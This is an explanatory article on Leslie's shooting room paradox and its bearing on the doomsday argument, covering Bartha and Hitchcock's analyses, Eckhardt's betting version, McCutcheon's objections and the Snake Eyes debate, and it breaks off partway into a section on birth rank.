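# Leslie's shooting room paradox and the doomsday argument

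## The dice game and the doomsday argument

The shooting room is a probability puzzle that John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, put forward in the 1990s. A group of people enters a room, and an executioner rolls two fair dice. If the dice show double six, the executioner shoots everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise the group leaves unharmed, a larger group enters, and the executioner rolls again. Each person who enters seems to have a 1 in 36 chance of being shot, yet about 90% of all who ever enter die. Leslie used the game to examine the doomsday argument, a way of reasoning from the number of humans born so far to the conclusion that humanity will probably end sooner than people had assumed. Philosophers disagree about what someone in the room should expect and about whether the game is a good model of human history.

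### The rules

Authors use different group sizes. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, have one person enter in the first round, nine in the second and ninety in the third, with each later group ten times as large as the one before. Nobody enters twice. Everyone who enters counts as a player, whether or not the executioner shoots them.

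With these numbers, 10ⁿ⁻¹ people have entered by the end of round n, and in every round after the first, nine tenths of them are in the latest group. So if the first double six comes in any round after the first, exactly 90% of the players die. A double six in round one kills the only player.

Nothing forces a double six to come up. The chance of getting through n rounds without one is (35/36)ⁿ, which is about 49% for 25 rounds, 6% for 100 rounds and less than one in a trillion for 1,000. Adding the chances that the game ends in round one, in round two, and so on gives

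1/36 + (35/36)(1/36) + (35/36)²(1/36) + … = (1/36) / (1 − 35/36) = 1.

The game therefore ends with probability 1. An endless run of other rolls is conceivable, just as a coin could land tails forever, but such a run has probability zero.

Bartha and Hitchcock suppose an infinite population, a room with movable walls and an immortal executioner, so that the game can continue until a double six comes up, however long that takes. The Earth's actual population would run out in round eleven, which calls for nine billion new people, and the chance of a double six before then is only about one in four. Much of the later dispute depends on the assumption of an infinite population.

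Other group sizes produce the same kind of puzzle, as long as the last group outnumbers all the earlier ones combined. With groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, slightly more than 90% of the players die. In some versions the group doubles each round, and a little over half die.

A risk of 1 in 36 is compatible with a death rate of 90%. Frequencies tend to match risks when each person's fate is independent of everyone else's and the results so far do not influence when the counting stops. The shooting room violates both conditions. A single roll settles the fate of a whole group, so the ninety million people in round nine live or die together, and the game stops as soon as a group is shot. Even if people went in one at a time, this stopping rule would make the share of players shot, averaged over many games, about 10% instead of 2.8%. The growth of the groups raises it to about 90%. Bartha and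 Hitchcock point out that the same difficulty arises in drug trials when researchers are ethically obliged to continue treatments that seem to help and stop those that do not.

### George and Tracy

The harder puzzle is what a person should believe, and answering it requires distinguishing two kinds of probability. Chance is the objective probability of an outcome, such as 1/36 for double six with fair dice. Credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The 90% death rate is a frequency, and it is not obvious whose credence, if anyone's, should match it.

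Bartha and Hitchcock tell a story about a man, George, and his mother. George is in the room and the executioner is about to roll. George understands the rules but does not know which round it is. He knows that he will die if and only if the dice show double six, which has a chance of 1/36. He has no hint of how the dice will fall, so his credence that he will die should also be 1/36. This follows from what the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle, that credence should match known chance unless one has evidence about the outcome itself. A glimpse of the dice after they landed or a list of the dead would be such evidence.

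His mother, Tracy, also understands the rules. She learns that George was a player and that the game is over, but not whether he survived. She reasons that a finite number of people entered the room, that George was one of them, and that at least 90% of them are dead. Since she knows nothing that distinguishes George from the others, her credence that he died is 0.9, more than 32 times George's own.

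George and Tracy can each support their figure with a true count. If the first double six falls in round 36, one roll in 36 was fatal, in line with George's figure. But if the mothers of all the players hear the same news as Tracy, nine in ten of them have lost a child. George and Tracy have almost the same evidence about the dice, so a difference in evidence doesn't easily settle their disagreement. Tracy's only extra information is that the game has ended.

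That piece of news ought to be worthless. Write D for "George dies" and F for "the game finishes". Someone who learns F should move to the credence

P(D given F) = P(D and F) / P(F).

If P(F) is 1, the denominator is 1 and the numerator is P(D), so the credence in D does not change. Now suppose George telephones Tracy from the room before the roll. She has every reason to agree with his credence of 1/36. Later she hears that the game is over, and her credence jumps to 0.9. But she was already certain during the call that the game would end, so if the news justifies 0.9 when it arrives, it is hard to see why she had to wait for it.

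So either at least one step is wrong, or the rule about news of probability 1 fails here. Bartha and Hitchcock look for the answer in how the executioner picks players from an infinite population.

### Where the puzzle comes from

Leslie came to the shooting room through his work on the doomsday argument, which he defended in a series of papers from 1989 onwards. One of them, "Time and the Anthropic Principle", began as a contribution to a meeting in Leningrad in November 1990 and appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1992. In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, Leslie (2008) refers readers interested in the shooting room to pages 235–236 and 251–256 of his book *The End of the World* (1996) and to the preface of the 1998 paperback.

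Bartha and Hitchcock credit Leslie with the original formulation. The puzzle spread quickly, and in 1999 they joked that anyone who had been to a recent philosophy conference had probably seen people arguing about it in the hotel bar.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is older than the shooting room paradox. Leslie writes in *Anthropic Prediction* that the cosmologist Brandon Carter investigated the argument in a 1983 lecture but only hinted at it in the printed version. Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989, and the physicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

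The doomsday argument starts from a person's birth rank, their position in the order of all human births. In *The Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) simplifies the future to two possibilities, a total of 200 billion humans ever born or a total of 200 trillion. Before considering their own birth rank of about 100 billion, the person in the example gives the smaller total a credence of 5% and the larger one 95%, perhaps because they expect humanity to settle other planets.

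The next step needs a premise about how to treat one's own position. Leslie's informal version is that people who lack evidence to the contrary should think of their position as fairly typical. Bostrom's more exact version is the self-sampling assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your reference class who ever actually exist. The reference class is the set of observers among whom a person counts themselves for this purpose, and in the doomsday argument it contains all humans, past, present and future. On the SSA, the probability of having exactly this birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion. If the total is 200 trillion, it is 1 in 200 trillion, a thousand times smaller. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, then gives the new credence in the smaller total:

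(0.05 × 1/200 billion) / (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98.

The probability of the short history has risen from 5% to 98%, and the odds have moved from 19 to 1 against it to 1,000 to 19 in its favour. The exact birth rank makes no difference as long as it is below 200 billion, because all available ranks are equally likely under either hypothesis. Bostrom used 60 billion and reached the same result.

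Leslie compares this to drawing names from a hat. Suppose a person knows their name is in the hat, and is 98% sure that it holds a thousand names and 2% sure that it holds only ten. If their name is among the first three drawn, they should raise the probability that the hat holds ten names from 2% to about 67%. Somebody's name had to be drawn early in either case, but it was much less likely to be theirs if the hat held a thousand.

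The argument shifts a person's credence, so their final credence depends on their initial one. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 1 in 10,000 chance would raise that to about 9%, and could still be fairly confident of a long future. Leslie insisted on this point. He also thought that people could improve the odds by taking the dangers more seriously, so he did not see the argument as a reason to despair.

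The shift depends on the SSA. Under the rival self-indication assumption (SIA), a person treats their own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. The larger total contains a thousand times as many people, so existing raises its odds by a factor of a thousand, and the birth rank lowers them by the same factor, leaving the 5% unchanged. In the notes to his *Preprint archive*, Bostrom suggests that Dennis Dieks had this idea first, and lists a 1994 paper in which Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page show the cancellation. Bostrom argues against the SIA.

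### Why a growing population resembles the room

Population growth links the argument to the dice game. Leslie (1999) estimates in *Risking human extinction* that roughly 10% of all the humans who have lived so far are alive now. If humanity ended soon, people living today would have had quite an ordinary place in its history, but if it lasted many more centuries and spread through the galaxy, they could be among the earliest 0.001% of humans.

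If the population grew tenfold with every generation, and each generation ran a 1 in 36 risk of extinction, humanity would be in the shooting room, with generations in place of rounds. Extinction would be unlikely in any given generation, yet the last generation would contain about 90% of all the people who had ever lived. Bartha and Hitchcock say that Leslie devised the paradox to present a version of the doomsday argument in which people in a geometrically growing population should think it highly probable that they belong to the final generation. Real growth has been far slower than tenfold per generation. By Leslie's figure, a catastrophe today would catch 10% of all humans so far, so the two cases are alike in structure but not in the size of the numbers.

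A person alive now can reason as George does, by estimating how likely causes of extinction such as nuclear war or a deadly virus are to strike in this generation. They can also reason as Tracy does, by asking what share of all the people who will ever live do so near the end. Leslie thinks the second kind of reasoning should raise the estimate that comes from the first. If Tracy's 0.9 rests on a mistake, Leslie's argument may contain the same mistake.

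In *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, a message to an internet mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) wrote that other members had convinced him that the correct probability was 1/36, and he called the game an explicit counter-example to the doomsday argument. He added that Leslie already accepted that a person could know things that would make the argument harmless, but denied that anyone today knows such things. For Leslie, the difference concerns whether the outcome is genuinely undetermined before the dice land.

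## Leslie and Eckhardt on what a player should expect

Leslie held that a player's chance of dying depends on whether the dice are deterministic. If nothing about the world beforehand fixes how they will land, the chance is 1/36 and the player can expect to survive. If the dice are deterministic, the chance is 90% and the player should expect to die. William Eckhardt, a futures trader who also wrote on probability, disagreed. In "A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday" (1997), he argued that anyone about to face a roll of fair dice should answer 1/36, even though most players will die.

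### Indeterministic and deterministic dice

Suppose the dice are indeterministic and George is waiting for the roll. There is no fact yet about whether he will die or how many players there will be, since another group will enter only if the roll is not double six. Tracy's reasoning treats George as a random member of a completed population, nine tenths of it dead. No such population exists while he waits, so he cannot reason this way. He should use the chance of double six, which he knows is 1/36.

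With deterministic dice, the state of the world before anyone enters already fixes the round in which the first double six will appear. Even if nobody can work out which round that is, the list of players and their fates is as definite as it would be if the game had already ended. George is on the list, and about nine in ten of the people on it will be shot, but he has no idea whether he is one of them. In a passage from *The End of the World* that Bartha and Hitchcock quote, Leslie tells a player in this position that "you must expect disaster", because disaster will come to over 90% of the people who are ever in it.

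A defender of Leslie can strengthen this by questioning the basis for George's 1/36. That figure relies on Lewis's Principal Principle, which applies to chances, but Lewis thought that a deterministic world contains no chances other than 0 and 1. If he was right, 1/36 in such a world is only the long-run proportion of rolls that show double six. The 90% is also a proportion, and it concerns people in George's own situation, so it is not obvious why he should prefer the figure about rolls to the one about people.

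Still, the distinction has strange consequences. Suppose the executioner replaces the dice with a device that converts digits of π, from a stretch nobody has computed, into dice results. Mathematics fixes those digits. A second device uses radioactive decay, which is indeterministic on the usual understanding of quantum physics. The two devices would look the same to a player, with double six turning up about once in 36 results and no usable pattern. Yet on Leslie's view the player should be close to despair in front of the π device and fairly calm in front of the radioactive one. A player with ordinary dice who thought determinism as likely as not would have to average the two answers and put the risk of death at about 46%.

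### Objections to the distinction

Bartha and Hitchcock think Leslie's argument contains a fallacy. As they reconstruct it, George believes that the set-up is deterministic, infers that the game is determined to end, and so comes to believe that it will end, which puts him in the same position as Tracy. But determinism implies only that some outcome is already fixed, and for all George knows, that outcome is a game in which double six never comes up. They grant that if George did believe the game would end, he should put his risk at 90%, though their case for this assumes that he is equally likely to have any place in an endless queue.

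This objection matters in Bartha and Hitchcock's own analysis because George, who was certain from the start that the game would end, can no longer be confident of that once he learns that he is a player. Someone who rejects their analysis will find the objection much weaker.

Hanson attacked the distinction more bluntly, calling Leslie's appeal to non-determinism "sloppy thinking". He complained that Leslie regarded such issues as beyond Bayesian modelling and used that as an excuse for not giving exact calculations.

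An ordinary coin toss suggests why determinism is irrelevant, which Hanson's short message does not explain. Before a fair toss, a person's credence in heads is 1/2. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is settled, but the person's credence should still be 1/2 because they have learned nothing about which side is up. Similarly, a settled but unknown dice result gives George no new evidence about whether he will die.

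Leslie could reply that the coin case has no counterpart to the list of players. On his view, determinism matters because it means George already belongs to a complete population. But belonging to a population does not make someone a random member of it. A person who joins a queue an hour before the doors open belongs to the crowd that will eventually attend, but has good reason to think they are near the front. Leslie's argument also requires that George have no reason to think he is likelier to occupy some places among the players than others.

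Leslie still used the distinction nine years after Bartha and Hitchcock's paper, in *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, to defend the possibility of an endless afterlife. The doomsday argument seems to count against such an afterlife because it discourages people from thinking they are extremely early. Leslie answered that in a non-deterministic world, arguments of this type "may prove unable" to support a strongly pessimistic conclusion.

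### Can George and Tracy both be right?

Another of Leslie's ideas might seem to let George and Tracy keep their different figures. In *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument* (1997), Leslie imagines that someone randomly divides 100 people into groups of 90 and 10, without telling anyone which group they are in. Each person should be 90% confident of being in the large group, but also knows that everyone in the other group has equally good reason to think that theirs is the large one. Leslie concludes that justified belief can be relative to the observer in a rather paradoxical way.

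Bostrom replies in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?* that the argument relies on an ambiguity between sense (what an expression means) and reference (what it refers to). "My group" has the same meaning for everyone but refers to different groups depending on who uses it. Bostrom accepts that chances can be observer-relative in other, non-paradoxical ways.

Suppose two of the hundred people, Ann and Ben, discover that they are in different groups. The probability that Ann is in the large group and Ben in the small one is 90/100 × 10/99, which equals the probability of the reverse, 10/100 × 90/99. Each should therefore lower their probability of being in the large group from 90% to 50%, and they then agree. George and Tracy are making claims about the same man, and they can tell each other everything they know by telephone. If they still disagree after that, the example of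 the two groups does not justify their disagreement.

### The game with money

Eckhardt replaced the shootings with bets. Each player stakes $100 that the dice will show anything except double six. The rounds otherwise run as before, and a series ends when the house wins. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, a later paper on the puzzle, quotes at length the passage in which Eckhardt remarks that the shootings only complicate the question of how to bet. The paradox remains, because the house can announce beforehand that at least 90% of all players will lose, yet it is offering them a very good bet. At even money, a player gains $94.44 on average.

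Eckhardt returned to the argument in "The Betting Crowd", a discussion in *Paradoxes in Probability Theory* (2013). He answers that the dice alone determine the odds. If George were betting alone, his risk of losing would be 1/36. It remains 1/36 when nine other people, or nine million, bet on the same roll, because their presence does not affect how the dice land.

The size of the crowd affects how many people lose. With groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, a series that ends in round seven produces 111,111 winners and a million losers. The losers all lost on the same roll, so as evidence about the dice they count as one loss, while the winners count as six wins. Counting people instead of rolls gives the last roll nine times the weight of all the earlier rolls together, because more people bet on it.

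Gamblers have long tried to exploit the same effect at roulette. A gambler bets $1 on red and doubles the stake after every loss. If red comes up on the fifth spin, the gambler has lost $15, won $16, and is $1 ahead. More than half of all the money staked was on the winning spin, although the gambler won only one spin in five and every spin favoured the casino. In the shooting room, the house raises its stakes by adding players instead of dollars, and it finishes every completed series ahead although every roll favours the players. Doubling systems fail in real casinos because gamblers run out of money or reach the table limit, and the house in Eckhardt's game would similarly need an unlimited supply of players.

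Eckhardt also considers someone who plays in hundreds of separate series. Suppose a woman plays once in each of 720. Her bets depend on 720 different rolls, so she should lose about 20 of them and, at even money, end up about $68,000 richer, even though about nine tenths of the players lost in almost every one of those series. This record is a good reason to accept the bet, but it assumes that her entry into each series had nothing to do with how that series would end. If the house instead waited until each series was over and then picked a name from the list of players, about 650 of the 720 people it picked would have lost.

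This difference is central to Eckhardt's solution. In the passage quoted in *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, he writes that "you should not consider yourself random until the game series is over". Before the roll, a player has only about a 3% chance of ending up in the losing majority, because there is a 3% chance that this group will be the last. Once the series is over, the majority exists, and someone can pick a player from the whole list. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* takes this to mean that a player who has not heard the result may raise their credence in losing to 90% when the series ends. The paper objects that this violates Reflection, the principle that present credence should equal the credence one expects to have after gaining more evidence.

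### Three versions of the game

Leslie's answer depends on whether the outcome is already fixed, and Eckhardt's on whether the series is over. Three versions of the game help separate these conditions from a third, which is how a particular person becomes a player.

The executioner rolls the dice after George enters, and nothing that brought George into the room gives him a clue about how they will land. His risk would be 1/36 whichever round he knew he was in, so he doesn't need to know the round. Eckhardt puts George's risk at 1/36, and Leslie agrees as long as the dice are indeterministic.

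Before anyone enters, the executioner rolls the dice until double six comes up and seals each result in a numbered envelope. Everyone in the population has a draft number, which is their place in the queue from which he calls players. These numbers were assigned without regard to the dice. In each round he opens the next envelope instead of rolling. Who will die is therefore already fixed when the first player arrives, so Leslie's reason for expecting disaster seems to apply.

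But suppose George's draft number puts him in round four. He will enter only if the first three envelopes contain something other than double six. Since the rolls were independent, the probability that the fourth envelope contains double six is still 1/36. The same is true for every other round. Sealing the results early gives George no information he can use, so on this reasoning Eckhardt's figure applies here as well.

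Leslie's defender can sort the possibilities by the length of the game instead. If the game lasts four rounds, 900 of its 1,000 players die, and if it lasts five, 9,000 of 10,000 die. So George's chance of dying seems to be 90% whatever the length. Unlike the argument from rounds, this argument assumes that, for every possible length, George is equally likely to have any of the draft numbers that the executioner will call. Bartha and Hitchcock show that no countably additive probabilities can satisfy that assumption when the queue is endless. The sealed results alone therefore don't justify 90%.

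They would do so if the executioner used them to choose the players. Bartha and Hitchcock describe a game in which he knows when double six will come up and rigs the draft numbers so that George is certain to take part. Suppose he gives George a random place among those who are going to play. One game in 36 ends in the first round, in which case George is the only player and dies. In all other games he has a 90% chance of being in the last group. His overall risk is

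1/36 × 1 + 35/36 × 0.9 ≈ 0.90.

The results are just as settled as in the honest version. The risk is higher because George's place now depends on them.

Suppose someone draws a name at random from the list of players in a finished game. On that list, 90% of the players died, or all of them if the game ended in round one. Before looking up what happened to the person drawn, anyone should therefore be about 90% confident that the person is dead. This holds whether or not the dice were deterministic, and it requires no assumption about the queue, because the draw makes every player equally likely to be picked.

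Finding a particular name on the list is different from drawing a name at random. Suppose Tracy finds George on the complete list of a hundred players from a game that lasted three rounds. The list does not show who was in which round, so her credence that he died should depend on where she thought he was in the queue. One distribution that Bartha and Hitchcock mention gives draft number 1 a probability of 1/2, number 2 a probability of 1/4, and so on. If those were Tracy's probabilities, her credence that George was among the last ninety players, who died, would be about 0.1%. If she thought that all hundred places were equally likely, it would be 90%.

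So the fact that the series ends is not enough to make a player a random selection. In the original story nobody draws George's name from a list. To reach 90%, Tracy has to suppose that George was equally likely to be in any place in an endless queue.

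## What changes when the supply of players is infinite

The assumption of equal places causes no problems when the queue is finite, so Bartha and Hitchcock begin with a game capped at a fixed number of rounds, an idea they credit to Richard Johns. If the executioner never rolls double six in those rounds, the last group goes free.

### A game with three rounds

Suppose the cap is three rounds, with groups of one, nine and ninety. The first player always enters, the nine enter with probability 35/36, and the ninety with probability (35/36)². The average number of players per game is therefore

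1 + 9 × 35/36 + 90 × (35/36)² ≈ 94.8.

On average, one in 36 of the people who enter each round die. That makes about 2.63 deaths per game, which is exactly 1/36 of the players. But double six comes up in only 8.1% of games, and all the deaths are in those games. On average, a thousand games would turn out like this:

| | Games | Players | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double six comes up | 81 | 2,923 | 2,634 |
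| No double six | 919 | 91,896 | 0 |
| All games | 1,000 | 94,819 | 2,634 |

About 90% of the players in the top row die, compared with 1 in 36 of all players. Someone who knows only that George played should use the bottom row, then switch to the top row on learning that the game ended with double six. George and Tracy are both right here. Learning of the double six justifies raising the probability that George dies from 1/36 to 0.9 because that ending was far from certain. Given that George played, its probability was only 2,923/94,819, or about 3.1%.

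Raising the cap makes a game without double six very rare. Yet such games account for about 97% of the expected number of players, because each extra round has ten times as many places as the one before and is only slightly less likely to happen. So however high the cap is, someone who learns that George played should be about 97% confident that double six never came up.

### Credences that favour early places

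Without the cap, the population is infinite, and George has a credence for each draft number he might have. If these credences are countably additive, they must add up to 1. They cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal credences would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity otherwise. The credences must therefore shrink towards zero along the queue, and nearly all of George's confidence must go to some finite stretch at the front, though that stretch can be as long as he likes.

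Bartha and Hitchcock's first result is that with any such credences, George and Tracy should both put his risk at 1/36. To see why, let qₙ be the credence that George's draft number puts him in round n, if the game gets that far. He plays in that round if none of the first n − 1 rolls is double six, and he dies if the next roll is:

P(plays in round n) = qₙ × (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹

P(dies in round n) = qₙ × (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/36.

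The second line is 1/36 of the first in every round. Adding up all the rounds gives P(dies) = 1/36 × P(plays). Since the qₙ add up to 1, P(plays) is a positive number no greater than 1, and dividing by it gives

P(dies given that he plays) = 1/36.

Neither the sizes of the individual qₙ nor Tracy's news makes a difference. An endless game has probability zero, and George has a positive probability of taking part, so when Tracy learns that he is a player, she remains certain that the game will end.

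Tracy argued that George's risk is 90% whatever the length of the game. Suppose George thinks he is equally likely to have any of the first million draft numbers and certain not to have a later one. Those million people fill the first seven rounds. If the game ends within seven rounds, his risk is about 90%. If it goes on longer, he has already left the room unharmed. Given that he plays, the probability of a longer game is about 97%, which brings his overall risk back to 1/36. Limiting his possible numbers to the first million has the same effect as a cap. Other countably additive credences may have no sharp cut-off, but the probability that George is in the last group must still fall towards zero as the game gets longer.

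### Equal places in an endless queue

George has no evidence that he is near the front, and Bartha and Hitchcock regard the bias towards early places as the weakness of their first analysis. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian pioneer of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, made a similar complaint about an infinite lottery. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha 2004) explains that countable additivity forces a person who knows nothing about the draw to put nearly all their confidence in a finite set of tickets. Some philosophers reply that any real device for picking a whole number would favour the low ones. Bartha answers that this is a fact about chances, and that someone who doesn't know how the device works may still have no reason to prefer one ticket to another.

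The second result therefore makes every draft number equally likely. Whatever finite length the game has, George now has a 90% risk (or 100% if it ends in round one, which no longer carries any weight). His risk before the roll is still 1/36. Both figures can be correct only if

P(game ends given that he plays) = (1/36) / 0.9 = 5/162 ≈ 3.1%.

The other 157/162, about 97%, is the probability that double six never comes up. The capped game approaches this figure as the cap rises. George's total risk is then 5/162 × 0.9 + 157/162 × 0 = 1/36.

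On this account, Tracy was wrong to remain certain, after George phoned, that the game would end. Hearing that he was a player should have made her about 97% confident that it would never end. Learning later that it had ended would then greatly surprise her, and would raise her credence that he had died from 1/36 to 0.9.

Ordinarily, evidence cannot lower a probability of 1. If George has a positive chance of playing, the usual formula for conditional probability keeps the probability that the game ends at 1 after we learn that he plays. But a game that ends uses only finitely many people from an infinite queue. If George is equally likely to be anywhere in that queue, his chance of playing is not a positive number, so the formula can't be applied.

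Bartha and Hitchcock compare this to a dart that is equally likely to hit any point on a square board. The probability of hitting the horizontal line across the middle is zero, but given that the dart hit this line, the probability that it landed on the left half should be 1/2. One way to justify this is to widen the line into a thin strip, find the proportion of the strip that lies on the left, and take the limit as the strip narrows.

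Bartha and Hitchcock apply the same idea to the game using nonstandard analysis. This branch of mathematics adds infinite whole numbers, larger than every ordinary whole number, and infinitesimals, greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Both obey the usual rules of arithmetic. Bartha and Hitchcock set the cap at an infinite number of rounds and give each place in an infinitely large population the same infinitesimal probability. The calculation for the capped game then works as before, and the probability of no double six, given that George plays, differs from 157/162 only by an infinitesimal, which they drop.

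In this version, George can enter in a round whose number is infinite, which was not part of the original story. Bartha and Hitchcock therefore remove the infinite rounds, then the infinite draft numbers. "George plays" then no longer has a usable probability of its own, so they replace it with a slightly larger event that does, as with the strip around the line. Moving the boundary of that event changes the resulting ratios only infinitesimally.

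The final credences are ordinary numbers between 0 and 1, but they are not countably additive. Given that George plays, the probability that the game lasts exactly n rounds is zero for every n, but the probability that it lasts some finite number of rounds is 5/162.

### McCutcheon's objections

The mathematician Randall McCutcheon criticised both results in *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, the 2018 preprint that contains the Reflection objection to Eckhardt.

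A bookmaker could exploit a player who puts her chance of losing at 1/36 before the roll and knows that she will later put it at 0.9. Before the roll, she would accept $3 for a promise to pay $100 if she loses, since she expects that promise to cost her $2.78 on average. Once the series is over, but before she hears her result, she would expect it to cost her $90 and would pay $89 to get out of it. She would be $86 worse off whether or not she had lost, and she could have predicted this before the roll.

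Bartha and Hitchcock's first result avoids the problem. McCutcheon imagines that all the players meet after the game and can count how many came. With countably additive credences, the player's later credence in having lost depends on the number present, but its expected value before the roll is exactly 1/36.

McCutcheon objects to this result, arguing that people with the same evidence should have the same credences about their own draft numbers. Suppose they all give number 1 a probability of 1/2, number 2 a probability of 1/4, and so on. A bookmaker offers each of a hundred people an even $1 bet that they have number 1. Each thinks the bet is fair, but at most one can win, so together they lose at least $98. Other countably additive credences allow a similar trick if the group is large enough.

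A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. It usually counts against one person's credences, but here no individual is certain to lose. McCutcheon thinks the group's loss still counts because its members have the same evidence and regard each other as peers. The abstract of the final version of *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* (2019) no longer mentions Dutch books and refers instead to "other vulnerabilities".

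A person who treats all places as equally likely is vulnerable to a different Dutch book. If they give every ticket in de Finetti's lottery a probability of zero, they should be willing to promise to pay $1 if ticket 1 wins, asking nothing in return, and to make the same promise for every other ticket. One ticket must win, so they lose $1. De Finetti replied that this takes infinitely many bets, and that a sum of infinitely many fair bets need not be fair. Bartha suggests that a person can regard any two tickets as equally likely without assigning a probability to either.

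The more serious objection to equal places concerns the roll after George's. What is the probability that he survives and that the next group dies? His own roll must not be double six and the next one must be, so the dice suggest

35/36 × 1/36 = 35/1296 ≈ 2.7%.

On Bartha and Hitchcock's second analysis, the game ends with probability 5/162, and if it does, 9% of the players are in the last group to survive. The probability that George is in that group is therefore 5/162 × 9/100 = 1/360. Given that he survives, the probability that the next roll is double six would be only 1/350, although the dice are fair and he has learned nothing about that roll. McCutcheon points out that Bartha and Hitchcock used the Principal Principle to justify 1/36 for George's own roll. It is hard to see why they should apply it to his roll but not to the next one.

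The capped game suggests where 1/360 comes from. When the cap is high, about 90% of players on average are in the last permitted round, after which there are no more rolls. Only the remaining tenth or so can survive and see the next group die, so the probability of that outcome is about a tenth of 35/1296. This makes sense in the capped game. In the endless game, another roll follows every round that the players survive, yet the second analysis still gives 1/360.

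Equal places also conflict with Reflection if George is about to learn his draft number. Whatever the number is, he will then know his round and be certain that double six will come up eventually. So his credence that the game will end is 3.1% now, but he knows it will soon be 100%.

Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, discusses a similar example from the mathematician Lester Dubins. A person is about to see a number that they think is equally likely to come from de Finetti's lottery or from a source that produces 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Whatever number appears, it had probability zero in the lottery, so they will become certain that it came from the other source. They know this before they look, yet they still give that source a probability of only 50%.

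Howson considers this a real inconsistency and proposes as a rule that if every statement in an infinite list has probability 1, so does the claim that they are all true. This would forbid the lottery, because "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on each have probability 1 but cannot all be true. *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) defends de Finetti instead, and concludes that people should not always revise their credences by the standard rule. That would be a problem for Bartha and Hitchcock, because George is supposed to reach his credence of 5/162 by following that rule when he learns that he is a player.

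### An infinite average

McCutcheon's diagnosis is that the paradox needs an infinite expected number of players. Every game that ends has a finite number, but the average over all possible games is

1 + 9 × 35/36 + 90 × (35/36)² + …,

and after the second term each term is almost ten times the one before. The St Petersburg game has the same feature. In that older puzzle, a coin-tossing game pays out a finite sum whenever it ends, but its average payout is infinite.

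George's and Tracy's ways of counting can give different death rates because the expected number of players is infinite. If the expected players are sorted by the round in which they enter, 1/36 of them die in every round. If they are sorted by the length of the game, at least 90% die for every length. With a finite total, both methods would have to give the same overall death rate. With an infinite total, neither gives a proportion of the whole, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. In the capped game the total is finite, and the players who survive games without a double six bring the overall death rate down to 1/36.

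McCutcheon tests the diagnosis by reversing the odds. In the "Brutal Room", players win their bets and the game continues only if the dice show double six. The groups still grow from one to nine to ninety, and the supply of people is still unlimited, but most games end in the first round. The average number of players is only 35/26, or about 1.35.

McCutcheon supposes that such games have always gone on and always will, and that everyone plays in exactly one. A player then has a probability of 26/35, about 74%, of being in the first round of her game. These probabilities are countably additive, and they also make her equally likely to be any of the people at the meeting afterwards. Before the roll, her credence that she will win is 1/36. She has a 13/18 probability of finding herself alone at the meeting, in which case she lost. Otherwise she will have a 10% credence that she won. The average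 of her later credences is

13/18 × 0 + 5/18 × 1/10 = 1/36,

so she satisfies Reflection.

The same method fails in the shooting room. The probability of being in the first round is 1 divided by the average number of players, and that average is infinite. With these group sizes, the average is finite only if the chance of continuing after each round is below 1/10, but in the shooting room it is 35/36. The paradox therefore requires both an unlimited supply of people and groups that grow fast enough to outweigh the falling chance of reaching them. McCutcheon offers no answer to the original puzzle and doubts that a fully satisfying one exists.

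### The Snake Eyes debate

In 2023 the puzzle led to a long argument on Manifold, a website where people bet on the answers to questions. Daniel Reeves asked whether the probability of dying in a version called Snake Eyes was 1/36. In this version, each group is twice as large as the one before, and a roll of two ones is fatal. When the game ends, slightly more than half of the players die, so the other proposed answer was about 1/2.

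*The Snake Eyes Paradox* (Reeves and Ivanhoe, 2023) argues for 1/36 in two ways, by raising a cap without limit and by using countably additive credences. It also shows that, as the cap rises, the probability of no double one, given that a person is chosen, approaches 17/18. Opponents thought a never-ending game could be ignored because its probability was zero. *Snake Eyes Cross Examination* (Reeves and Ivanhoe, 2023) replies that such a game would have infinitely many players, and that zero times infinity cannot simply count as zero.

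The two sides also disagreed about how to cap the game. If the last group dies when the supply of people runs out, the answer approaches 1/2. Reeves and Ivanhoe objected that this kills people whose roll was not a double one. Excluding games that end without a double one also gives about 1/2, but it discards roughly 17 in 18 of the cases in which a given person plays.

The blog post *Snake Eyes Paradox* linked the answer to the self-sampling assumption. Under that assumption, each possible game length keeps its original probability and a player is equally likely to be anyone in the game, so the risk is about 52%. The self-indication assumption instead weights longer games more, in proportion to their number of players. These weights grow without limit, and the post found no well-defined answer. It concluded that the market should resolve to "no".

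Manifold's *Markets by Daniel Reeves* lists the question as resolved "yes" at 100%, with 200 traders. The market's rules had allowed people to cap the game, let the last group survive and then raise the cap without limit. Under that procedure, the risk is 1/36 at every cap.

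## Whether the game is a fair model of human history

The doomsday argument could be sound even if a player's risk is 1/36, provided human history differs from the game in the right way. Eckhardt thought there was no such difference, and claimed in his 1997 paper that people who infer an early end from their birth rank make the same mistake as players who expect to die. Both treat themselves as random members of a population that isn't complete.

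### Birth as a random draw

Eckhardt rejected what he called the human randomness assumption, which lets a person treat their birth rank as if someone had drawn it at random from the ranks of all humans who will ever live. *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (Franceschi 2009) discusses his alternative, a machine that ejects numbered tokens, one a minute, and stops after either 50 or 100. Token 7 comes out in the seventh minute in both cases, so it is no evidence of how many will follow.

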